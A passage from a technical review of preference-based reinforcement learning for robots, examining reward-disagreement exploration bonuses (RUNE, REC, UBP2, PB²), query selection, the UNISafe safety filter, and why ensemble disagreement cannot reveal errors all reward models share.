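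This creates a problem. When the average scores already favour the clip that the teacher chose, training can reduce the loss further just by making the reward models agree more. Merk, Geles and colleagues, in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, a revised version from April 2026, warn that the models can collapse to nearly identical predictions. To prevent this, REC adds a second term to the loss:

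$$\text{loss}_\sigma=(\bar\sigma-\sigma_{\text{target}})^2.$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average spread over all the steps in the judged clips, and the target is 0.05. An average spread of either 0.01 or 0.09 adds 0.0016 to the loss, so training pushes the average toward 0.05 from either side. The spread can still vary from step to step, and the term doesn't directly constrain it outside the judged clips.

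In RUNE, the spread on judged clips should shrink as the teacher answers more queries, but the target in REC counteracts this shrinkage. This matters for any alarm that relies on the same spread.

Before each round of training, REC also tests every reward model on the newest answers and resets the worst one to random weights. That model then learns from all the answers collected so far. Merk and colleagues expect this to remove models that predict badly and to stop the ensemble from becoming too uniform. A reset could therefore raise disagreement even if the drone's behaviour hasn't changed, at least until the reset model has finished training.

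### What REC's results show about the bonus

Merk and colleagues added the parts of REC to Preference PPO one at a time. They tested each version on the powerloop and on a simulated two-legged walker, using 1,000 answers from a scripted teacher. The table shows the highest score reached during training, averaged over three runs. The first row shows PPO trained directly on the hand-written reward used for both the teacher's answers and the scores.

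| Training method | Drone powerloop | Walker |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO with hand-written reward | 432.4 | 930.7 |
| Preference PPO | 238.9 | 719.0 |
| + new preference formula | 281.0 | 777.5 |
| + disagreement bonus | 153.9 | 829.4 |
| + resets (complete REC) | 382.4 | 815.1 |

On the powerloop, REC reached 88% of the score that PPO achieved with the hand-written reward, while Preference PPO reached 55%. But the bonus alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Adding it lowered the drone's score from 281.0 to 153.9, and the score rose to 382.4 only after Merk and colleagues added the resets. They didn't test the resets without the bonus, which might have worked just as well or better.

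The bonus did appear to help the walker, raising its score by about 52 points. In their revised paper, Merk and colleagues write that the new preference formula and the bonus contributed the largest individual gains on both tasks. Their drone scores contradict this, since the bonus lowered the score and the resets produced by far the largest gain.

Three runs are also very few for a task this variable. The standard deviations for the drone range from 81 to 191 points, and many runs never got beyond an initial half-flip. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that this variation kept them from showing statistical significance in every case. The drop from 281.0 to 153.9 could be due to chance, as could some of REC's overall gain.

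Merk and colleagues also trained a drone on a real person's answers. The person saw 1,064 pairs of clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Of the usable answers, 76 were ties, and in the other 924 the hand-written reward favoured the same clip as the person only 60.7% of the time. The scores in the table are based on the hand-written reward, so they measure success by a standard that this person often disagreed with.

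The policies then flew a real 220-gram drone without further training. Merk and colleagues report that all four versions in this test performed continuous powerloops: PPO with the hand-written reward, Preference PPO, REC with scripted answers and REC with human answers. Another REC policy learned a vertical figure-eight from human answers, with no hand-written reward. The flights show that a policy trained with a disagreement bonus can work on real hardware, but Preference PPO performed the powerloop without one. All the exploration took place in simulation, where crashes could not damage the drone.

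### UBP2: planning with three kinds of uncertainty

RUNE and REC add the bonus to the reward that trains the policy. In UBP2, short for Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning, a separate planner uses the bonus to choose what the robot does while it is still collecting answers. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train ensembles of three kinds of network: reward models, dynamics models and value functions, which estimate future return. The planner uses the dynamics models to imagine what would happen over the next $H$ steps, with $H$ set to 7 or 11, and gives each imagined sequence the score

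$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\bar r_t+\lambda_r u^r_t+\lambda_d u^d_t\bigr)+\gamma^H\bigl(\bar q_H+\lambda_q u^q_H\bigr).$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average predicted reward and $\bar q_H$ is the average estimate of the return after the last imagined step. The three $u$ terms are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value, each with its own weight $\lambda$. The planner samples 512 action sequences, keeps the best 64, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this for six rounds. The robot then carries out only the first action and plans again.

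UBP2 measures uncertainty about dynamics and value by how much the networks disagree. For reward, it uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, another measure of disagreement, meant to separate missing knowledge from noise. The algorithm also adjusts the three weights as it learns, raising a weight when the current policy's actions are less uncertain than those of a slowly updated copy of the policy and lowering it when they are more uncertain.

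While the planner is in control, UBP2 also trains an ordinary policy on the learned reward, without any bonus for uncertainty. This policy takes over once the robot has used up its query budget. The planner serves as an exploration policy and the learned policy as a task policy, much as in Plan2Explore. In UBP2, however, both train during the same period, and the planner pursues the task as well as new information.

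Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with other methods on ten Meta-World tasks, using a simulated teacher and 10 to 15 runs per task. They discarded the most extreme runs and averaged success over all of training, so a method that learned faster scored higher. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for MRN and 60.8% for RUNE. It had the highest score on nine tasks, while RUNE did best at pressing a coffee-machine button. The difference was largest on some of the harder tasks, such as opening a drawer, where UBP2 scored 77.7% and RUNE scored 35.9%.

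Planning alone doesn't explain this lead, because a version of UBP2 with no uncertainty bonuses and a simpler way of choosing queries averaged 62.6%, only slightly more than RUNE. UBP2's advantage was less clear on two tasks that used camera images. It did about as well as the version without bonuses at making a walker walk, and worse than the methods without a planner at making a simulated cheetah run.

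Reward uncertainty seems to be the least important of the three bonuses. When Nabail and colleagues removed only the reward bonus, the average fell from 76.1% to 75.5%, and success at opening a door rose from 70.7% to 84.5%. Removing only the value bonus lowered the average to 74.3%, and removing only the dynamics bonus lowered it to 69.8%. These tests used five runs per task, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

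The value bonus still rewards the robot for some reward disagreement after the direct bonus is removed, so removing the direct bonus doesn't show that the planner can do without reward disagreement. Each value function trains on the scores of one reward model, so when the reward models disagree, the value functions tend to disagree too. Consistent with this, adding the reward bonus to the dynamics bonus raised the average by 3.5 points, but by only 0.6 when the value bonus was also present. Reward disagreement also still influenced which clips the teacher judged.

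Nabail and colleagues also tried turning the bonuses into penalties after training, to see if the robot would act more cautiously. Success at pressing the coffee-machine button fell from 86.2% to 51.0%, and at opening the drawer from 77.7% to 30.8%. They suggest that the uncertainty in UBP2 is useful for guiding exploration but may not reliably measure risk. The test combined all three uncertainties and compared a cautious planner with the learned policy, so it can't show how well reward disagreement alone would identify danger.

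### What UBP2's regret bound assumes

UBP2 comes with a mathematical guarantee about regret, the total return a robot loses over $N$ episodes by not following the best possible policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than $N$, the average loss per episode approaches zero. Nabail and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{regret}\le O\!\left(H^3\sqrt N\,\bigl(\Gamma_d^{3/2}+\Gamma_r^{3/2}\bigr)+e_q\right).$$

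The terms $\Gamma_d$ and $\Gamma_r$ are the most that a given number of noisy measurements could reveal about the dynamics and the reward. They grow slowly with $N$ if both functions are smooth enough. The last term, $e_q$, is the total error in the value estimates, and it also has to grow more slowly than $N$.

The proof relies on optimism, meaning that the planner's score for a policy is at least as high as the policy's true return, apart from errors in the value estimates. The robot therefore won't permanently overlook a good option because of a low estimate. If an option looks good only because the models are uncertain, trying it should provide the information needed to correct the estimate.

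For this to hold, the planner must always find the sequence with the highest score, and the uncertainty about value must be proportional to the accumulated uncertainty about dynamics and reward. The proof also assumes that the models are well calibrated. For the reward, this means that

$$|r(s,a)-\bar r(s,a)|\le c\,\sigma(s,a)$$

for every state and action at once, where $r$ is a reward function consistent with the teacher's preferences and $c$ is a known number. Wherever the spread is small, the error must then be small too, which rules out a large shared error. Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, satisfy this condition if the reward is smooth enough. UBP2 actually uses ensembles of neural networks, and Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be as well calibrated.

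They also acknowledge that the proof doesn't fully account for learning from preferences. The quantity $\Gamma_r$ describes what the robot could learn from noisy measurements of the reward itself, but in practice the robot gets only comparisons between clips that the teacher judges. Visiting an uncertain state may therefore not improve the reward models. The guarantee supports exploring where the models are uncertain, but it doesn't show that UBP2's neural networks will find every error in the learned reward.

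### When the bonus ends

The three methods give the bonus very different roles by the end of training.

| Method | Weight on reward disagreement | What ends the bonus | Is the final policy trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUNE | 0.05, then steadily less | A fixed schedule | Yes, with a shrinking weight |
| REC | About 0.8 on average | Nothing | Yes |
| UBP2 | Adjusted during training | The last query | No |

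RUNE's schedule does not depend on how many queries remain. Suppose the teacher answers 50 queries every 10,000 steps, so a budget of 1,000 lasts 200,000 steps, and the policy updates once per step. With the fastest decay rate, the bonus has practically disappeared before the second round of queries, and the robot explores without it for most of the time the teacher is available. With the slowest rate, the weight is still at about 14% of its starting value when the queries run out, and it takes another 260,000 steps to fall to 1%. During those steps, the robot still earns a small bonus for visiting states that the teacher will never judge.

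In UBP2, the bonus lasts exactly as long as the queries do. The settings that Nabail and colleagues report imply that, out of a million steps, the planner hands over control after about 100,000 on the tasks with the smallest query budgets and about 520,000 on the task that takes longest to use its budget. So the robot never gets a bonus for uncertainty that no future answer could reduce, although some of the states it visits may never be judged.

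REC's published algorithm has no rule for reducing or ending the bonus. The settings in the revised version by Merk and colleagues suggest that the drone's queries end early, because ten rounds, 400,000 steps apart, would take about 4 million of the 30 million training steps. After the last round, the reward models no longer change, so their disagreement about any given state stays fixed. The drone can keep earning the same bonus for that disagreement during the remaining 26 million steps or so.

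## Whether the states a robot is sent to are then judged

A reward-disagreement bonus is highest where the reward models have little feedback, so it draws the robot toward states and actions unlike any that people have compared. If nobody then judges what the robot does there, the robot ends up where its learned reward is least reliable. The REC drone is an extreme case, because it can keep earning its bonus for 26 million steps after the last query.

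### Visiting is not judging

A robot can reduce disagreement among its dynamics models on its own, for example by pushing a cup and recording what happens. Disagreement among its reward models about the push falls reliably only if someone judges a clip of it, or of something similar enough for the models to generalise. Retraining on judgements of unrelated clips may also change the reward models' scores for the push, but the scores could move closer together or further apart.

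*Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates the effect on exploration with a row of cells. The leftmost cell holds a small reward, the rightmost a large one, and the rest nothing. An optimistic agent starts with a high estimate of the reward in every cell. If it can see every reward, it tries a cell, lowers its estimate and moves on. If the reward is hidden, the estimate stays high after a visit, and the agent has no reason to try anything else. A bonus for reward disagreement is a kind of optimism, and behaviour that nobody judges is like a cell with a hidden reward.

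Much of a robot's behaviour may go unjudged. With 100 queries, each showing two clips of 50 steps, a teacher sees at most 2% of a run of 500,000 steps.

### Four outcomes for one push

Suppose three reward models score a push that sends a cup off the table at 0.90, 0.10 and −0.40. The average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.54. The bonus leads the robot to try the push, and what happens next depends on the teacher.

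If the push appears in a query, the person will probably prefer the other clip, in which the cup stays on the table. After a few such answers, the models might give scores of −0.55, −0.60 and −0.65. The spread would then be only about 0.04, and the low average would discourage the push. A single answer may not be enough, because it applies to the whole clip and doesn't identify which of the 50 steps was bad.

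If the push enters the replay buffer but no query includes it, the spread stays near 0.54 and the robot still earns a bonus for returning. This can be useful while the teacher is still answering queries, since every return adds another clip of a falling cup and makes the teacher more likely to see one.

After the query budget runs out, returning to a state no longer helps, because no further answers can change its score. RUNE's bonus fades on its schedule and UBP2's stops, but REC's continues. With REC's average weight of about 0.8 on the spread, pushing the cup off the table is worth $0.20+0.8\times0.54\approx0.63$. Holding the gripper just above the handle, with an average score of 0.60 and a spread of 0.016, is worth about 0.61, so the robot favors the push.

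The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is optimistic about rewards that the agent can still observe and pessimistic about rewards that it can never observe. A state that remains unjudged after the last query should therefore count against an action that leads to it, whereas REC's bonus favours that action.

In the fourth case, a person judges the push and gets it wrong. Perhaps the camera shows the arm moving smoothly but doesn't show the floor. If people keep preferring that clip, the models might settle on 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. The spread is about 0.04, the same as after the correct answers, but all three models now reward the robot for pushing cups off tables. The bonus has nearly gone and the region now counts as judged, yet the learned reward is worse than before.

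Hu and colleagues found a real example with a simulated cheetah that was supposed to run. The scripted teacher scored clips only on forward speed, so it ranked a clip of the cheetah moving forward while lying down above one of it standing still. People would typically rank them the other way. The cheetah trained on the script's answers sometimes rolled over, while one trained on human answers moved more naturally.

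*RIME* (2024), which deals with mistaken preference labels, gives a bound on how far such errors can spread. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $\delta$ on average over the states and actions that a policy encounters, the policy's expected future reward is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an average error of 0.02 per step could become an error of 2 in the return. The average covers only what the policy encounters, so a bonus that changes where the robot goes can raise $\delta$ without changing the reward models at all.

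### The case for RUNE's bonus

Liang and colleagues intend the bonus to lead to the first outcome. They send the robot to uncertain states to produce more informative queries. RUNE also selects queries by disagreement, so states with a high bonus should often supply the clips the teacher sees.

Returning to an unfamiliar place can make it much more likely to be judged. Suppose a round of ten queries draws its 20 clips, each 50 steps long, at random from the last ten episodes of 1,000 steps. If the robot spent 100 consecutive steps in the place in just one of those episodes, the chance that at least one clip shows part of that visit is about 27%. If it spent 100 consecutive steps there in every episode, the chance rises to about 97%. Selecting clips by disagreement should raise both figures. Repeated visits are therefore useful while queries continue, although the same persistence makes the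 bonus harmful after the last query.

The main direct evidence for better reward learning is a comparison with the true reward on Door Open and two other tasks. Liang and colleagues used EPIC distance, which removes differences between two reward functions that cannot affect which policy is best, such as a change of scale. It then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate over a chosen sample of states and actions. A distance of zero means the two functions are equivalent. By this measure, RUNE's learned reward got closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's did, and sooner.

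Liang and colleagues sampled the states from a robot acting at random to get wide coverage. A robot arm moving at random probably doesn't open many doors, so the sample may contain few of the states that matter most for a trained policy. It may also miss the unusual states that a robot learns to reach when it is trained with a bonus. The result suggests that RUNE improves the learned reward in general, but it doesn't show that the reward is accurate in the states the trained robot visits.

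RUNE's higher success rates partly fill this gap, because the benchmark measures success independently of the learned reward. A robot stuck in states that nobody had judged would be unlikely to open the door. But a success rate measures only whether the door opened, and people may also care whether the robot knocked anything over on the way.

### Queries about behaviour the robot has abandoned

A query can concern something the robot did long ago and no longer does. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment and first demonstrated it with an agent moving across a flat square towards a goal in one corner. The agent could move up to one unit in each direction per step. A scripted teacher answered eight queries about five-step clips, one query at a time, and preferred clips closer to the goal.

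Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with three ways of choosing queries: at random, by disagreement, or from the agent's most recent behaviour. The first query was random in every case. They plotted the next few queries and found that the clips chosen at random or by disagreement typically lay outside the area that the current policy visited. The agent learned much faster with queries about recent behaviour.

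The same mismatch appeared on three simulated walking and running tasks, where the clips that PEBBLE selected for its queries by disagreement were unlikely under the current policy. Changing only how the clips were selected made them much more likely under that policy and considerably improved performance.

The full method, QPA (query-policy alignment), usually draws queries at random from the last ten episodes. It also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each judged clip into many shorter ones. With 100 queries, QPA scored 803 at making a walker walk, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for a learner given the true reward. The gains on robot-arm tasks were smaller. Success at opening a drawer rose from 58% to 65%, and at opening a door from 80% to 84%, with large variation between runs.

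Hu and colleagues tested whether including some broader queries would help by drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole replay buffer, which they called "query explore". Performance on the walking and running tasks declined, which they attribute to the low chance of finding high-reward behaviour by searching old experience.

This is evidence against spending queries on old clips, but only indirect evidence against RUNE, because the extra queries were random and the robot had no disagreement bonus. Such a bonus might even reduce the mismatch by bringing the current policy to the states that a disagreement-based query rule favours. The evidence also conflicts with earlier results on query choice. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that selecting queries by disagreement or by the uncertainty of a single prediction worked better than the other methods they tried.

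Part of the difficulty is that disagreement measures how much the models have yet to learn about a clip, not how much the policy would gain from having it judged. Christiano and colleagues had already described selection by disagreement as a crude approximation, and suggested that queries should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information in the answer.

That value depends on what the answer is for. Hu and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a robot that is learning to pick up blocks while its overseer gives feedback about not harming people. They count the query as potentially wasted because the feedback doesn't help the robot grasp a block. But the answer could be one of the more useful ones for anyone who wants the learned reward to remain reliable when the robot behaves differently.

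Hu and colleagues also distinguish exploration in the robot's actions from exploration in the choice of queries. QPA's learning algorithm rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, and performance fell when they removed that reward. Their results therefore favour letting the robot try new things and asking about what it has just tried. A disagreement bonus could fit this approach, although QPA uses a single reward model and so has no disagreement to reward.

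### Staying near the current policy

Asking only about recent behaviour has a drawback. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe PoLiCER, which chooses clips according to how likely the current policy is to produce them. They find that this alone can make the guidance too local, so that the reward model overfits to early answers and overestimates rewards. PoLiCER therefore also resets the reward model and the associated value estimates at times that depend on the value network's output. With both parts, it outperformed existing methods on a range of walking and robot-arm tasks.

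Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE) widens the robot's behaviour gradually. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that reward models are reliable on behaviour that resembles their training clips but less so on unfamiliar behaviour. They consider errors close to the current policy the most urgent, because those errors directly misguide its next update. PPE sends the robot into nearby areas with few samples, then mixes familiar and unfamiliar clips in the queries. It used both feedback and robot experience more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

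PPE thus combines limited exploration with queries about the results. UBP2 also links exploration to queries, but without staying close to the current policy. Nabail and colleagues prioritize queries about pairs of clips with high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty, so a state that the planner targets because its reward is uncertain is also a good candidate for a query.

Ni and colleagues use a more conservative bonus in SENIOR. A state that resembles nothing in the preferred data earns almost no bonus, however new it is. This reduces the risk that the robot is left in states nobody has judged, but it also gives the robot little incentive to visit very different states and learn what people think of them.

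*SPEAR* (2026) adds variety without measuring uncertainty. A robot arm starts with a reward written by a vision-language model and collects preference queries while it learns. When its return under that reward stops improving, the arm switches to the reward learned from preferences. Its episodes then alternate between the learned policy and random actions, with fewer random stretches as training continues.

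### Exploring with three agents

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, use several agents to keep the clips varied. Three agents share one reward model. The first, called the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest of the group. A separate network estimates which agent produced each state, and agent $i$ receives

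$$\hat r(s,a)+\lambda\ln q(i\mid s),$$

where $q(i\mid s)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ came from agent $i$, and $\lambda$ is 0.25 or 0.5 depending on the task. Before rescaling, the logarithm is −0.11 for a state that the network attributes to the right agent with 90% probability. It is −1.10 for a state that could equally well come from any of the three, so the agents do better by spreading out.

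PB² limits how far its agents can spread. An agent gets the bonus only while its return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's. After each round of queries, the other two agents restart from copies of the anchor's networks, and the bonus stops for 5,000 steps while they adapt to the new reward.

A maze experiment shows how the agents can correct a mistaken reward. After the same four answers, the reward models in PB² and QPA both gave high scores to an area in the upper left that did not lead to the best outcome. QPA's agent was still going there after 20 answers. One PB² agent had found a better route by the twelfth answer. Comparisons between its clips and those of the other agents raised the route's score, and by the sixteenth answer all three agents were heading the right way.

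Driss and colleagues compared the methods on two navigation tasks with very small query budgets. The table shows average returns over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Queries | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2D Navigation | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
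| PointMaze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 |
| | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 |
| | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² did best in six of the eight comparisons. RUNE did worse than PEBBLE, the same method without the bonus, in six of the eight. The standard deviations are often 40 to 80 points, so no single difference between RUNE and PEBBLE is strong evidence. Still, one would expect this pattern if the bonus leads the robot to more uncertain states than the teacher has time to judge. Liang and colleagues found an advantage for RUNE in experiments where the teacher answered between 500 and 20,000 queries. The tasks also differed, so the number of queries may not fully explain the different results.

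Varied clips also help when the teacher is unreliable. In one test, the teacher answered at random whenever the returns of two clips differed by less than 10%. When training a walker to walk, PB² scored about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well on the walking and running tasks.

Driss and colleagues then replaced the diversity bonus with an ordinary ensemble, giving each agent its own reward model. On the walking and running tasks, this version behaved much like QPA. In an illustration from 2D Navigation, the models' scores looked very similar and the agents' paths overlapped. Driss and colleagues conclude that ensembles of reward models lose their diversity quickly. The navigation scores are less clear-cut, since the ensemble version did better than QPA with four queries (−321 against −406) and six (−168 against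 −285).

If the models do come to agree this quickly, a disagreement bonus will fail to send the robot to some unjudged states, because the models already give them similar scores without good evidence.

### When the unjudged region shrinks

A disagreement bonus shrinks the set of states the teacher hasn't judged if the teacher can keep up with the new behaviour the bonus produces. Whether the teacher can keep up depends partly on the number of queries and partly on where the clips come from. In the earlier calculation, a single visit of 100 steps had a 27% chance of appearing in a round of ten queries drawn from the last ten episodes. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, PEBBLE's query buffer held 100 episodes, and drawing at random from that many would reduce the chance to about 3%.

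RUNE's results with hundreds or thousands of queries suggest that a small bonus can meet this condition, at least with a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes. With four to 20 queries, a small bonus probably often fails to meet it. Once the queries stop, no bonus can shrink the region, and any remaining bonus only rewards the robot for being there.

The evidence for this is indirect, because success rates and EPIC distances don't measure what the teacher saw. A direct test would track the states that earned the largest bonuses and count how many later appeared in a query or closely resembled a state that did. It would also need to check the teacher's answers against what people want, because wrong answers can remove disagreement too.

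## Disagreement as a warning that the reward has failed

High disagreement might be a useful warning that a learned reward is wrong, even though low disagreement doesn't prove that it is right. To build an alarm, an engineer needs to track a signal, such as the average reward disagreement over a run, and use a reference set of normal runs to set the threshold above which the signal counts as abnormal.

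Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of failing runs that set off the alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy runs that do). False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If 5 in every 100 runs fail, an alarm with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags four failing runs and about 9.5 healthy ones, so roughly 70% of its alarms are false.

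### Setting a threshold from normal runs

How much disagreement counts as high varies between ensembles, because disagreement depends on the scale of the scores, the design of the networks and how long they have trained. The threshold for a warning therefore has to come from runs of the same system. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this threshold without assuming that disagreement follows any particular distribution.

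Suppose engineers have checked 99 runs and found them healthy. They record the highest disagreement in each run, sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. If a new healthy run comes from the same source, its highest disagreement is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. For $n$ runs and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. A 10% rate requires at least nine healthy runs, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

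The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that drew a random number for each run would also satisfy it, but would detect about 10% of failures. The detection rate depends on whether failing runs produce more disagreement than healthy ones, and testing that requires data from failing runs.

### UNISafe, an alarm with a fallback policy

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, an alarm of this kind that also takes control of the robot when triggered. UNISafe learns a world model from recorded runs, some with labelled failures such as a fallen tower of blocks. A classifier then predicts whether each state the world model generates is a failure.

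A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its data. In one example, a simulated car heads for a forbidden region that the recorded runs never entered. As soon as the car enters the region in the model's predictions, the next prediction places it somewhere safe. A safety system that relied on this prediction would miss the danger.

UNISafe therefore also trains an ensemble to predict the next internal state. It measures disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which UBP2 uses for reward, and computes it for each combination of state and action. The action matters because the world model can predict a familiar-looking state even when the action is unfamiliar. In a driving test, a detector based only on how common the predicted states were in the data recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% when it also took the action into account.

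To set the threshold, UNISafe uses recorded runs held out of training. Because individual steps are noisy, it ignores a fixed share of the highest disagreement values in each run and records the largest remaining value. It then applies the ranking rule to these recorded values. If the share is 5%, a healthy run of 100 steps can have five steps above the threshold without violating the guarantee. An alarm triggered by the first step above the threshold would therefore produce more false alarms than the guarantee seems to allow.

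UNISafe treats high disagreement as a kind of failure. It gives each imagined step the safety margin

$$\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\hat\epsilon-u)\bigr\},$$

where $z$ is the internal state, $u$ is the disagreement, $\hat\epsilon$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The classifier's output $\ell(z)$ is negative for a known failure, and the other term is negative when disagreement exceeds the threshold. Either one is enough to make the margin negative.

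A fallback policy then learns to keep the margin as high as possible, training entirely on imagined runs. A value network learns to predict the lowest margin the robot will reach even if the fallback policy takes over. Because this value is a minimum and not a sum, high margins later in a run can't offset an earlier low one. Before the robot takes an action from its task policy, UNISafe checks the value of the predicted next state. If that value is near or below zero, the fallback policy chooses the action instead.

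The driving test shows how much the threshold matters.

| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Set by conformal prediction | 95% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 43% | 2% |
| 0.3 lower | 96% | 15% |

This test suited the method well because the recorded runs never entered the unsafe region, so unfamiliar states were nearly always unsafe. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 attempts without a filter, in 30% with a filter that recognised only known failures, and in 20% with UNISafe. Replacing the Jensen–Rényi divergence with the plain variance of the ensemble's predictions lowered the failure rate to 18%, but the arm then ran out of time in 28% of attempts, compared with 8% using the divergence. A filter can therefore have a low failure rate simply because it stops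 the robot from doing much.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower fall, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and any new run come from the same distribution as the world model's training data. This is plausible for a robot that keeps doing the same job in the same place, but much less so for one that is still learning, because its policy changes and even later runs without failures differ from earlier ones. Retraining the reward models on new answers also changes how much they disagree, and an exploration bonus would change the runs further. A threshold set early in training may therefore be of little use later.

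UNISafe monitors dynamics, not reward. Disagreement in its ensemble can reveal uncertainty about whether the tower will fall. A single classifier trained on the labels determines whether a fallen tower counts as a failure, and the ensemble can't reveal a mistake in that classifier. The conformal method would work just as well with reward disagreement as the signal, but an alarm would then indicate uncertainty about the reward rather than the dynamics.

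### Untested rewards, split errors and shared errors

High reward disagreement can mean that a reward is untested, because nobody has judged similar behaviour and the models are extrapolating. Their average may still be right. A wrong average is a split error if the models disagree and a shared error if they agree. The table shows these cases for the cup, with invented scores.

| Condition | Behaviour | Model scores | Average | Score people would give | Spread |
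|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reliable reward | Gripper above the handle | 0.62, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.016 |
| Untested reward | Cup slid across the table | 0.90, 0.10, −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Split error | Cup pushed off the table | 0.90, 0.10, −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.54 |
| Shared error | Cup pushed off the table | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.60 | 0.04 |

An alarm with a threshold of 0.3 would go off for both the untested reward and the split error, because the models' scores are the same in both cases. Only a person's judgement separates them. Reward disagreement is therefore better suited to prompting a check than to stopping the robot automatically. An alarm about an untested reward isn't strictly a mistake, since somebody probably should look, but it would count as a false alarm if the run turned out to be fine.

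The alarm would not go off for the largest error in the table, because the models share it. Mistaken answers are one possible cause. Another is that models with the same design extrapolate in the same way to behaviour that nobody has judged, so they disagree little even where the reward is untested.

### Why agreement can hide a large error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how shared errors affect disagreement. They study language models that grade text, but the algebra applies to reward models for robots too. Suppose each of $J$ models gives a score equal to the true quality plus an error that averages zero. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one model's error and $\rho$ the average correlation between two models' errors. (Here $\sigma$ describes how wrong each model is, not the spread among the models.) The expected disagreement, measured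 as a variance, is

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J},$$

while the variance of the error in the average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With three models and $\sigma=1$, if the errors are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$), the expected disagreement is 0.67 and the error variance of the average is 0.33. If $\rho=0.9$, the expected disagreement falls to 0.07 and the error variance of the average rises to 0.93. Each model is as inaccurate as before, but the models now make mostly the same mistakes, which averaging can't cancel.

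Disagreement and the error of the ensemble's average always add up to $\sigma^2$. For models of a given accuracy, anything that makes their errors more alike therefore lowers disagreement and raises the error of the average by the same amount. An engineer who saw only the disagreement would mistakenly think the ensemble had improved.

Disagreement can still be informative because $\sigma$ varies, with reward models usually making larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour. If $\rho$ stays at zero and $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.1 to 1, disagreement and the error variance of the average both increase tenfold, and an alarm would work as intended. But a disagreement of 0.07 could come from small unrelated errors, which give the average an error variance of 0.03, or from large shared errors, which give it an error variance of 0.93.

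Adding models helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. With $\rho=0.9$, going from three models to 100 lowers the error variance only from 0.93 to 0.90. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of independent models, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$. For three models with $\rho=0.9$, this number is about 1.07, so the ensemble is hardly better than a single model.

The disagreement formula also assumes that no model scores consistently higher or lower than the others. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, so a monitor would have to put the scores on a common scale first.

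### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that neither the variance nor any other calculation from the models' scores can detect errors that all the models share. Suppose three models all give a clip 0.70. Its true quality could be 0.70, in which case the models are right, or −0.60, in which case each model is wrong by 1.30. The scores are the same in both cases, so any quantity computed from them is the same too. The proof generalises this example by adding an arbitrary amount to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged.

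Finding a shared error therefore requires outside information, such as fresh human labels, or an assumption about how the models' errors are related. The outside source can also be wrong. If an engineer compares the ensemble with one stronger judge, that judge's independent mistakes look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. With three unrelated models and $\sigma=1$, a judge whose own error variance is 0.25 would raise the apparent error variance of the average score from 0.33 to 0.58 without changing the disagreement. Using two outside judges with unrelated errors makes it possible to remove this distortion, but two similar language models probably wouldn't have unrelated errors.

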